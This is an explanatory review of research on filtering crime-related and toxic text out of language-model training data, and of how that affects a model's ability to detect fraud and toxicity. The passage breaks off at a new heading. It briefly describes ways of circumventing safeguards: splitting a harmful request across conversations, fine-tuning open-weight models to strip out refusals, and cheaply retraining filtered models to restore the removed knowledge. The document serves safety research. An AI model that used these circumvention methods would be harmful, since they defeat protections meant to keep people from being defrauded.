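# Removing crime knowledge from language models while keeping their ability to recognize crime

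## What it means to remove crime knowledge and what recognition requires

A large language model learns to produce text by training on an enormous body of writing. Some of that writing explains how people commit fraud, send phishing messages (emails that trick the reader into handing over passwords or money) and build malware (software that damages or spies on computers). Developers can try to remove this crime knowledge to make the model less useful to criminals, either by leaving the material out of the training data or by altering the model afterwards. But the same material may also help a model recognize crime, so a model without it could be worse at catching scams or helping their victims.

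### One fraudulent email

A company's accounts department receives an email that appears to come from a longstanding supplier. It carries the usual kind of invoice and asks the company to pay into a new bank account, but the supplier never sent it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counts this as business email compromise, a category with $3 billion in recorded losses in 2025, second only to investment fraud. The confirmed contribution of AI is still small. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI attributed a little over $30 million of that year's losses to AI-written emails and cloned voices, though it thinks its AI figures may be too low.

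Writing such an email takes preparation. IC3's *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam* describes fraudsters who study a company until they can identify the people and procedures involved in its wire transfers, sometimes by first sending phishing emails to get names and travel dates. They then write a request that closely imitates a genuine one.

The accounts clerk spots the email by comparing it with what is normal. The UK National Crime Agency's *Invoice Fraud*, an information sheet for businesses, lists the warning signs: claims of urgency, new bank details for a regular supplier, a slightly altered email address, and language unlike the supplier's own. Honest suppliers also change banks, so the clerk can't confirm the request from the email alone. The agency tells staff to call the supplier on a number they have used before.

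Refusing to write the email is different again because it requires inferring from the request what the notice is for. A notice of changed bank details is routine office work when the supplier asks for it.

Once the company has paid, it needs different help. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) advises victims to contact their bank at once and request a recall of the funds. *Mandate fraud*, from the UK police's Report Fraud service, adds that fraudsters sometimes scam a victim again by offering to recover the lost money.

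| Knowledge | Writing the email | Spotting it | Refusing to write it | Helping the company respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the scheme diverts a payment | Useful | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Typical signs: urgency, new account, near-copy of an address | Useful | Needed | Useful | Useful |
| Ordinary business correspondence | Needed | Needed | Useful | Useful |
| Facts about this company and its supplier | Needed | Needed | No | Needed |
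| How to verify a payment request | No | Needed | No | Needed |
| Clues to the user's purpose | No | No | Needed | No |
| How to recall funds and report the crime | No | No | No | Needed |

The entries are a judgment based on the official guidance, not on an experiment. All four tasks share the first three rows, but removal targets only the first two. No developer would remove ordinary business prose, and facts about a particular company usually reach a model through the user's prompt or a web search. A fraudster who already understands the scheme can ask for a polite notice of new bank details without mentioning fraud. For this email, removal might therefore hinder the criminal only slightly while doing more harm to the clerk's software. Malware may well be different, because writing it takes specialist skill.

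### How a model learns, and where removal acts

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, sets out the stages of a model's development. Developers first collect and clean a mass of text, largely from the internet. Pretraining comes next. Software splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from those before it. After each error an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside its network. The quantity that training reduces is the average loss

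L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69; at one tenth it is about 2.3. Researchers often use the loss on writing about a subject as a rough gauge of how much the model has learned about it.

A language model is trained the same way on instructions for committing crimes as on warnings about them. Training on a fraudster's manual or a police leaflet changes the weights so that the model better predicts similar text, and the model's "crime knowledge" is the combined effect of such changes.

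Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers fine-tune this model, which means training it further on a smaller amount of selected material. They show it examples of good answers and reward outputs that human raters prefer. Refusal training is part of this stage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a simple version that paired medical questions with one-sentence refusals and other requests with normal answers. In any such training, developers hope the model will generalize to requests outside the examples. They also use adversarial training, writing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) and training the model to withstand them. All this changes how the model responds, but most of what it learned in pretraining stays in the weights.

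Data filtering happens before pretraining. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, marks the unwanted documents or passages, and developers leave them out of the training data. Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model, usually through further training that damages performance on the unwanted subject while protecting it elsewhere. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops a method between these two, which steers the unwanted knowledge into designated weights during training so that developers can delete those weights later.

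### Deciding what to remove

Each of these methods needs a forget set, the material whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, the material on which performance should stay the same. Rathi and Radford put medicine in the forget set and neighboring fields such as biology in the retain set. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, at up to 1.8 billion parameters (weights), were too small to give a clear signal on dangerous abilities.

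The boundary is harder to draw for crime. Report Fraud's page for potential victims explains that criminals create addresses very similar to genuine ones and send fake invoices to make the request more believable. This also describes how to commit the fraud, so a classifier looking for such descriptions could reasonably flag the page. A developer who wants to keep it has to separate warnings from instructions by their purpose, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary.

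Two measures describe how well a filter follows the chosen boundary. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true targets, and recall is the share of all true targets that the filter flags. In an invented corpus of one million documents, 1,000 are fraud manuals. A filter flags 1,500 documents, of which 900 are manuals, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless documents that it flags, is only 600 in 999,000, or 0.06%. Lowering the threshold for flagging usually raises recall but reduces precision.

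These figures don't identify the 600 harmless documents that the filter removed. The loss hardly matters if they are a random sample of the internet, but if most of them are police warnings and bank advisories, the filter has removed the texts best suited to teaching recognition, even though its false positive rate looks excellent.

### Three recognition tasks, at two levels of detail

"Recognition" covers at least three jobs, and a model might keep one while losing another.

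The first is detecting crime in other people's material, for example when a company uses a model to check its incoming mail for scams. The possible errors are missed scams and false alarms, so recall, precision and the false positive rate apply directly.

The second task is judging requests made to the model itself. The model often has less evidence here, because it has only the user's words to go on and the harmful text does not exist yet. Testers have to count both how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones that resemble them (over-refusal), because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests alone.

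The third job is helping defenders, for example by explaining to the company how the fraud worked or telling a security team what a piece of malware does. Defenders need an analysis, because a yes-or-no label is of little use to them. To produce one, the model may have to draw on much the same detail as an attacker would.

All three can require coarse or fine judgment. Coarse recognition means identifying that a text concerns fraud, while fine recognition means telling a fraud attempt from a warning about one, a news report or a training exercise. A mail filter with only coarse recognition would block a bank's security bulletin about a scam along with the scam itself.

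Researchers can test whether a model still carries such distinctions with a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. For an activation vector h, a linear probe calculates w·h + b and uses the sign of the result to assign the text to one of two categories. Researchers fit w and b on labeled examples and leave the model unchanged. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the model's answers depend on it.

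Rathi and Radford fitted probes to models that they had trained on data without medical content. The probes distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. They did noticeably worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. So filtering can leave coarse recognition mostly intact while weakening fine recognition, at least in medicine. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to crime, because neurology and infectious disease are different topics with different vocabularies, whereas a scam and a warning about it share a topic and differ in purpose. The result is a good reason to test fine recognition separately, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the loss for fraud.

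### Putting the question measurably

Suppose a developer applies removal to one of two identical models. Let P be a score for production (generating usable harmful output), R a score for one of the recognition tasks at one level of detail, and G a score for general ability. ΔP, ΔR and ΔG are the amounts by which each score is lower in the model that underwent removal. Removal does what the developer wants when ΔP is large and ΔG is close to zero. If ΔR is also positive, there is a tradeoff between lowering production and keeping recognition.

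G has to be in the comparison because a model that has become worse at everything will also be worse at spotting scams, which wouldn't show the effect of removing crime knowledge in particular. The two models also have to be identical except for that removal. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* came close to this ideal. It trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch with identical settings, some on the full data and some on data without texts related to biological weapons, so that differences in their performance could be attributed to the filtering.

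Measuring P is the weak point. EleutherAI used a multiple-choice exam on background knowledge for biological threats, while Rathi and Radford used exams, the model's loss on medical articles, and graded answers to patients' questions. These mostly test knowledge, and a model that scored poorly on an exam about invoice fraud might still be able to write the fraudulent invoice email, which, judging by the table, may require little specialist knowledge.

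A single pair of models also gives only one point on what is probably a curve. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of their filter so that it removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and plotted the performance lost on medicine against the performance lost on biology. Plotting production against recognition in the same way would show how much recognition is lost with each further step of removal.

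### The case for removal and the case for doubt

The argument for removal starts from the weakness of refusals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that developers still cannot fully prevent models from giving users instructions for committing crimes. In one of its examples, a user who wants to hot-wire a car splits the task into two innocent-looking questions about ignition switches and asks them in separate conversations. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add outside filters, watch for abuse and ban users. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, those options largely disappear. Users can switch off the filters and train the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people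 have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. EleutherAI argues that a model that lacks knowledge of a harm can give a criminal little help even if it never refuses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work on biology in which filtering the training data also made a model much more resistant to retraining.

The argument for doubt is that a model may need to know about a harm to respond to it well. Rathi and Radford raise this worry about their own method, noting that it seems intuitively better to teach a model the dangerous material and then teach it how to react. Advice to people rests on the same idea. The National Crime Agency calls knowledge of invoice fraud "the best protection", and IC3 reports that businesses with a better understanding of the scam are more likely to recognize it. However, these bodies teach the outline of the scheme and its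 signs, which a clerk can learn without ever having forged an invoice. The human case therefore supports keeping some crime knowledge but doesn't show how much.

A model might also not need the knowledge in its weights if someone supplies it in the prompt. EleutherAI found that its filtered models answered questions about biological threats nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included the relevant scientific abstract. If the same is true of crime, a company could give a filtered model the agency's information sheet along with the suspicious email, but a fraudster could just as easily give it a fraud manual.

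Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering protects more durably when it removes a whole field of science or engineering than when it targets a simple tendency such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can work where harmful and beneficial abilities are closely intertwined, as with offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. Invoice fraud poses a similar but less technical difficulty, since the fraudster and the accounts clerk both rely on knowing how companies pay their bills.

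## Filtering documents out of the training data

The hard part of data filtering is choosing which documents to delete. People can't read several hundred million documents, so a program has to decide. The model can still learn from harmful documents the program misses, and deleting harmless ones removes useful things it would have learned.

### From blocklist to trained model

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) describes one such program in unusual detail. The main corpus held about 410 million web documents. The team aimed to filter out background knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. They defined that knowledge using WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on the subject, and the 24,453 scientific papers that accompany it.

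The program starts with a keyword blocklist. To build it, the team had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers and, in a second pass, keep only those relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that appeared too often in general biology papers. The final list had 6,178 entries, including names of viruses, cell types and laboratory materials. Software then searched every document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to be flagged and went into the training data without further checks.

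The other 8% can go on to a classifier, which evaluates passages instead of matching words. The team built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT, a small language model, on about 198,000 labeled documents. Nearly all the expert-labeled examples were scientific papers, so the team had another model rewrite many of them as lectures, articles and exams to help the classifier recognize the same knowledge in other forms. The classifier estimates how likely each part of a document is to be dangerous, and the filter removes the document if any part exceeds a threshold. The team set this threshold at 0.0105, so an estimated probability of just over 1% was enough. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main corpus. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

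The team tried several combinations. The strictest skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the main corpus (about 34.5 million documents) and 9.36% of the higher-quality text used in a shorter final stage of pretraining. A milder version filtered the main corpus the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of the text. The team then trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on each version, using 550 billion tokens each time and repeating a little text to make up for the deletions.

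Each run took about five days on 128 high-end processors. A developer who later finds that the filter let too much through would have to start again. Filtering out too much is easier to fix, because a developer can train dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, as Rathi and Radford point out.

### What the filtered models no longer knew

Multiple-choice exams can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. EleutherAI found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25%. Three other language models all chose the right answer to the same 405 questions from the options alone, so EleutherAI removed those questions. As a further check, the team measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing the model all four options together, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

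| Test | No filter | Blocklist throughout | Classifier added in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biological threats, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
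| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions. The blocklist removed 42% of that margin, and the milder filter removed half of it. When software scored each option separately, the blocklist model did no better than chance. Some of the margin that remained on the multiple-choice questions may therefore reflect test-taking skill rather than knowledge of crime.

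Filtering barely lowered the general scores. The small differences between columns mean little, since one filtered model gained seven points on LAMBADA for no obvious reason. A more serious reservation is that even the unfiltered model was weak. It scored 53% on the full exam, against 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a commercial product.

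### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several ways of scoring a document, from matching names on a list to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a verdict. Lacking labeled documents, they generated some by having Claude answer harmless science questions and having a version of it without refusals answer questions from the WMDP exam. They ranked the methods by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

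F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Claude scored highest, at 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run over the entire corpus. This ranking did not hold in practice. When the researchers had Claude double-check the documents that the small model flagged, the language model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. A filter's score on a convenient test set is a poor guide to its effect on a model. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

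With the small model alone as the filter, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the share of the margin lost is

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 1/3.

This is the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports. If we assume, as a simplification, that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly among the four options, the unfiltered model knew about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one about 7.7%. The reduction is real, since the reported uncertainty is only 0.4 points on each score, but it amounts to about three more wrong answers per hundred questions. At the chosen threshold, the researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. The result looks weaker than EleutherAI's, but the two studies used different models and different questions.

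### The documents deleted by mistake

EleutherAI tested its blocklist on about 30,000 labeled documents and measured a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02%. In a corpus with 10,000 target documents, a blocklist with 98% recall would catch 9,800 of them. If those were 44% of everything it deleted, it would delete about 22,300 documents, including some 12,500 that were not targets.

The real loss was probably greater, because targets made up 36% of the test documents and are surely much rarer on the web. The team did not measure precision on the main corpus, but it equals recall times the share of targets in the corpus, divided by the share of documents flagged. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the corpus. Assuming that 1% of the corpus consisted of targets, precision would be 0.98 × 1 / 8.42, or about 12%, and roughly 30 million of the 34.5 million deleted documents would be harmless.

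A small published sample of the deleted documents contradicts the claim in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* that the filter removed "only the relevant materials". The sample includes a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. The classifier's second check did not catch these errors either. EleutherAI concedes that its filters probably have high false positive rates.

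Many of the filter's mistakes concern the pandemic. The filter had learned to look for texts about dangerous viruses, and it also removed texts about life during an epidemic. This loss would barely affect scores on general exams, because they contain few questions on the subject.

### What a crime filter would delete

A crime filter would probably make the same kind of mistake by removing fraud warnings, court reports and write-ups of security incidents. This is an inference, since neither experiment filtered for crime. A blocklist matches words, and fraud warnings use largely the same words as fraud manuals. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that keyword rules cannot separate dangerous from benign knowledge in dual-use subjects generally, because the two share vocabulary and concepts.

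Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, had a related problem when collecting text to train a cybersecurity model at Cisco. Their list of about 800 security terms found most of the relevant documents but also many irrelevant ones. A trained classifier did much better, with an F1 of 0.924, but it only had to identify documents about cybersecurity, which is coarse recognition. A developer who wants to delete attack manuals and keep security bulletins needs a classifier capable of fine recognition.

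*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) sorts web pages by whether they discuss a harm or promote it. Under illegal activities, material that raises awareness of cybersecurity counts as discussion, and a detailed guide to financial fraud counts as promotion. In FineWeb, a widely used corpus of cleaned web text, 2.4% of pages discussed illegal activity and 0.9% promoted it. A filter that deleted every page on the subject would therefore have a precision of 27% (0.9 / 3.3), removing nearly three pages of discussion for each page of promotion. In Common Crawl, the raw collection behind FineWeb, promotion is slightly more common than discussion (0.8% against 0.6%), so the filter would be less precise on the cleaned text that developers prefer. The category also covers smuggling and drug markets, so the proportions for fraud alone may differ.

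The group's own classifier classifies pages by purpose as well as subject. On pages that promote illegal activity, it reached a precision of 77% and a recall of 75%. Given 10,000 such pages, it would remove 7,500, leave 2,500 in the corpus, and delete about 2,200 other pages by mistake, far fewer than the 12,500 in the blocklist example. Across all types of harm, most of its false alarms were pages that only report an incident, as court reports and incident write-ups do. The true error rates may be higher because the group scored the classifier against labels from another language model, which also makes mistakes.

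Some documents fit neither category. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of the methods intruders use, has an entry that explains how attackers collect passwords from a computer's memory and how defenders can detect this. A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or delete both parts, which is one reason to filter single tokens instead. Kassianik and colleagues found that a well-known quality filter rejects this page, so ordinary data cleaning may already leave a model with less defensive knowledge.

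Better classifiers would only partly solve this problem. Police warnings about invoice fraud describe the outline of the scheme, and a model trained on them learns it. For a simple fraud, a developer therefore has to either remove the warnings or accept that the model will learn how the fraud works. The conflict is less severe for malware, because a bulletin can describe what a program does without including its code.

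### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Filtered models can also still use information supplied in the prompt, and no classifier can fix that. To test this, EleutherAI took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. When given the abstracts, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

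Filtering therefore gives little protection against misuse by someone who already has the instructions. EleutherAI observes that such a person could read them without a model, so the extra help is limited. That seems right for exam questions but is less convincing for fraud, where the model can turn a general recipe into a hundred fluent emails, each fitted to a different company. Malware is harder to judge, because finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than writing a working program from a description.

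The same result is encouraging for detection. A company that puts a guide to common scams in the prompt can update it on the day a new scheme appears, without retraining the model. However, the experiment was easier than screening real email because it supplied the right abstract each time. Software that has to find the matching description for an email must already have partly recognized the scam, and a fixed guide leaves out schemes that nobody has written up yet.

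EleutherAI suggests that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of dual-use material that only trusted users can access. A bank's fraud team might qualify. The company can restrict access this way because it controls the prompt. With an open-weight model, anyone can put the material in the prompt.

The team found a way to block the use of dangerous text in prompts. Circuit breaking further trains a model so that its internal activations are scrambled when it reads such text, and models trained this way were harder to get answers from even when the prompt included the abstract. The same training might stop a model from using the bank's guide to scams. None of these studies tested it on crime, but a defense that disrupts how a model processes text about a subject is unpromising for a model that must also detect crime.

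### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to teach it what the filter left out. EleutherAI tested this by training its filtered models on the papers that had defined the target, for up to 10,000 weight updates and about 300 million tokens. It reports that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking alone. Even harmless further training on encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

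Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker with suitable text could reverse the effect of filtering for less than $100 of computing. Getting that text may be the larger obstacle. EleutherAI notes that the WMDP exams and their accompanying papers cost over $200,000 to produce, and that text with truly dangerous details might be even harder to obtain.

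Maiwald and colleagues also studied a case in which the removed data is freely available to the public. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from words. The researchers trained models of this kind, with up to 3 billion parameters, on data without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting others, and the gap widened with model size. The researchers then trained the models on the missing sequences, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. This extra training used at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the amount used in pretraining, and cost no more than about $80 for the largest model.

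Much writing about crime is as easy to obtain as those protein sequences. *RedSage* (2026) describes using a classifier to extract about 13 million cybersecurity documents, or 11.7 billion tokens, from FineWeb. That is nearly 40 times as much text as EleutherAI used in its attack. Most of it presumably doesn't teach crime, but an attacker would need only a small part. A filter for fraud or common malware would therefore probably be easier to undo than one for biological weapons.

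Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) add a theoretical objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that removing information from a model does not by itself guarantee that the model will relearn it slowly, although filtering can still help.

Developers can try to strengthen the effect of filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal pretraining on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a 1-billion-parameter model level with an unfiltered one. Using this method for crime could be risky, because a model trained to predict fraud manuals badly might also be bad at telling them from warnings about fraud.

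### Which recognition tests the researchers ran

These experiments provide almost no direct evidence about recognition. EleutherAI tested what its filtered models knew, what they could take from a prompt and how well they withstood attacks. It did not test whether they could sort dangerous documents from harmless ones or whether they would refuse requests. The models also had not had the chatbot training that would have taught them to refuse. Chen and colleagues measured knowledge and general ability but not detection or refusal, and left retraining and prompting to future work. Maiwald and colleagues measured predictions about viral proteins but not whether a filtered model could pick out a dangerous one. Mendu and colleagues built a detector but had not yet trained a language model on the text it would keep.

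EleutherAI came closest to testing refusals in a side experiment with two models from another research group. Both had 1.7 billion parameters and some training in following instructions, but one was trained on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text. That model was only slightly harder to corrupt by further training, and it was much easier to jailbreak with prompts that showed other harmful requests being granted.

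EleutherAI suspects that the difference depends on what the filter removes. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never sees them cannot learn it from the rest of the data. Toxic language and compliance with harmful requests are tendencies that don't depend on particular facts. Crime includes both kinds. Sophisticated malware requires exact technical detail, so the biology results may be a fair guide to it. The fraudulent invoice email needs little specialist knowledge, so the experiments on toxic text are the closer comparison.

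## How removing toxic text weakens toxicity detection

Researchers have measured how filtering affects recognition most directly for toxic language, such as insults, threats and slurs. Labeled examples are plentiful, and researchers can test whether the same model writes toxic text and whether it can detect it.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind made an early measurement of this effect in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a widely used corpus of web text, after deleting documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. A probe trained to detect toxicity had an F1 of 0.78 on the unfiltered model and 0.73 on the most strictly filtered one. The strictest filter deleted 78% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third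 its size, so part of the drop in F1 may reflect general weakness. But the damage was uneven, with the model's loss rising by 34% on the documents most likely to be toxic and by only 7% on those least likely to be.

### Filters at five strengths

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested both the detection and the production of toxic text. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include books, web pages, research papers and code. Before training, they deleted every document that Perspective scored above a threshold, which they set at 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. The score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so a threshold of 0.3 also deletes many documents that are probably harmless.

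To test detection, the team fine-tuned each model on labeled examples from three collections of offensive and hateful text, then measured its AUC on four test sets. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect sorting gives 100%. To test production, the team gave each model the beginnings of texts, sampled at least 25 continuations of each, and had Perspective rate them. In the table, detection is the average AUC over the four test sets, and production is the average change relative to the unfiltered model.

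| Filter | C4: text kept | C4: detection | C4: production | Pile: text kept | Pile: detection | Pile: production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88.9 | 0 | 100% | 88.6 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 removed | 97.7% | 88.3 | 0 | 99.1% | 88.2 | −1.9% |
| Above 0.9 removed | 94.9% | 88.1 | −9.0% | 97.4% | 87.8 | −9.2% |
| Above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | 87.5 | −23.8% | 90.8% | 87.7 | −18.1% |
| Above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | 87.3 | −35.0% | 80.7% | 87.2 | −26.7% |
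| Above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | 84.3 | −52.1% | 60.1% | 86.2 | −31.1% |
| Least toxic text removed | 92.2% | 90.1 | +15.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Each stricter threshold weakened detection on both corpora, but reduced toxic output much more. At a threshold of 0.7 on C4, detection AUC fell by 1.4 points while toxic output dropped by about a quarter. At the strictest threshold, toxic output halved and detection AUC fell by 4.6 points, or about 12% of its margin over guessing (4.6 / 38.9). A blocklist of rude words weakened detection about as much as the 0.5 threshold did, and on C4 it reduced toxic output less.

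Most of the sharp drop at the end came from DynaHate, a collection of hateful and harmless texts written to fool detectors. On its hardest test set, AUC fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, it fell by less than a point. A loss concentrated on deceptive examples would be worrying for crime detection, since scammers also write to avoid being detected. However, when the corpus was the Pile, the same threshold lowered AUC on that DynaHate test set by only 2.8 points.

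The team trained each model only once, so any single difference is hard to trust. They report two sets of scores for the unfiltered C4 model, which differ by 1.9 points on one test set, more than many of the filters' effects. The averages over all four test sets differ by only 0.1 points, so the steady decline in the table is probably real.

Perspective was used both to choose the text to delete and to grade the output, which could have exaggerated the fall in toxic output. Welbl and colleagues also had people rate their models' output, and these ratings confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity. The detection scores come from models that had just been fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on labeled examples, which may have taught them much of what the filter had removed. A filtered model that has to rely on a prompt might do worse. Longpre and colleagues suspect that the results would be similar,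 but they didn't test this.

### Removing books, and removing the blandest text

Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile. Removing books, about 7% of the data, reduced detection by 1.3% and toxic output by 6.2%. (These are relative changes; detection AUC fell by 1.1 points.) Books had the most profane and sexual content of any source, but they also ranked among the best-written text. Removing the general web crawl, 27% of the data, reduced detection by a similar amount, 1.9%, but reduced toxic output by only 2.1%, about a third as much as removing books did.

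Filtering also made the models slightly worse at tasks unrelated to toxicity. At the strictest threshold on C4, which removed 39% of the text, question answering scores fell by 2.7% on average. Longpre and colleagues note that having less data may be the cause. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment on very small models, deleting all toxic sentences, about 3% of the corpus, hurt general performance no more than deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences.

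The loss of detection is harder to attribute to the amount of text removed, and seems to depend on which text is removed. In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues deleted 54% of C4 because it looked poorly written, and detection improved by 1.8%.

The last row of the table shows a model trained after an inverse filter deleted the 8% of documents that Perspective scored as least toxic. This model did best on every detection test in the toxicity experiment. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend inverse filtering to developers who mainly want a good detector, and suggest controlling toxic output after pretraining. The evidence for this advice is weak because it comes from one run on one corpus, and deleting 8% of the documents raises the share of toxic text in the remainder by less than a tenth. The same filter also improved question answering by 1.7%, so the deleted documents may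 have been of little use for training in general.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the idea more strongly by adding abusive text to a clean corpus. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 20.1 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models at each step.

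The models became more accurate at judging whether statements from Toxigen were toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data grew. Their general knowledge hardly changed. Among models trained on equal amounts of text, scores on a multiple-choice exam rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% as the share grew further.

The researchers then looked for the difference inside the models by fitting a probe to each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Average probe accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The average gain was small, but more heads in that model separated toxic from harmless text especially well.

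Two features of the design favor this result. Li and colleagues held the amount of clean text constant, so the models with more 4chan text also trained on up to 28% more text overall. The 4chan posts also came from the forum's "politically incorrect" board, so they closely matched a test about hostility to minorities. The experiment shows that a model detects a kind of abuse better after reading a lot of it, but gives less evidence about whether the model becomes a better judge of harm in general.

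Li and colleagues were more interested in what happens after pretraining. They used steering, which finds the direction in a model's activations that best separates toxic from harmless text and pushes the activations toward the harmless side while the model writes. They steered the 30 heads whose probes were most accurate. The table gives the toxicity of the output, from 0 to 100, and the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages its general ability.

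| Steering | Clean model: toxicity | Clean model: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. But with weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and it lost much less of its general ability. The benefit was greatest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model under the same steering.

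Other methods gave mixed results. After DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good answers, the gap was under two points. A set of 200 automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded against the steered clean model 46% of the time and against the steered 4chan model 38.5% of the time, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be chance.

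These results concern the text a model generates, but steering works only if the model can distinguish toxic from harmless text. They suggest that a model can be easier to correct if its training data included examples of what it should avoid, though Rathi and Radford got a different result when they trained models to refuse after filtering medical text from the pretraining data.

### Why a rare concept may be hard to isolate

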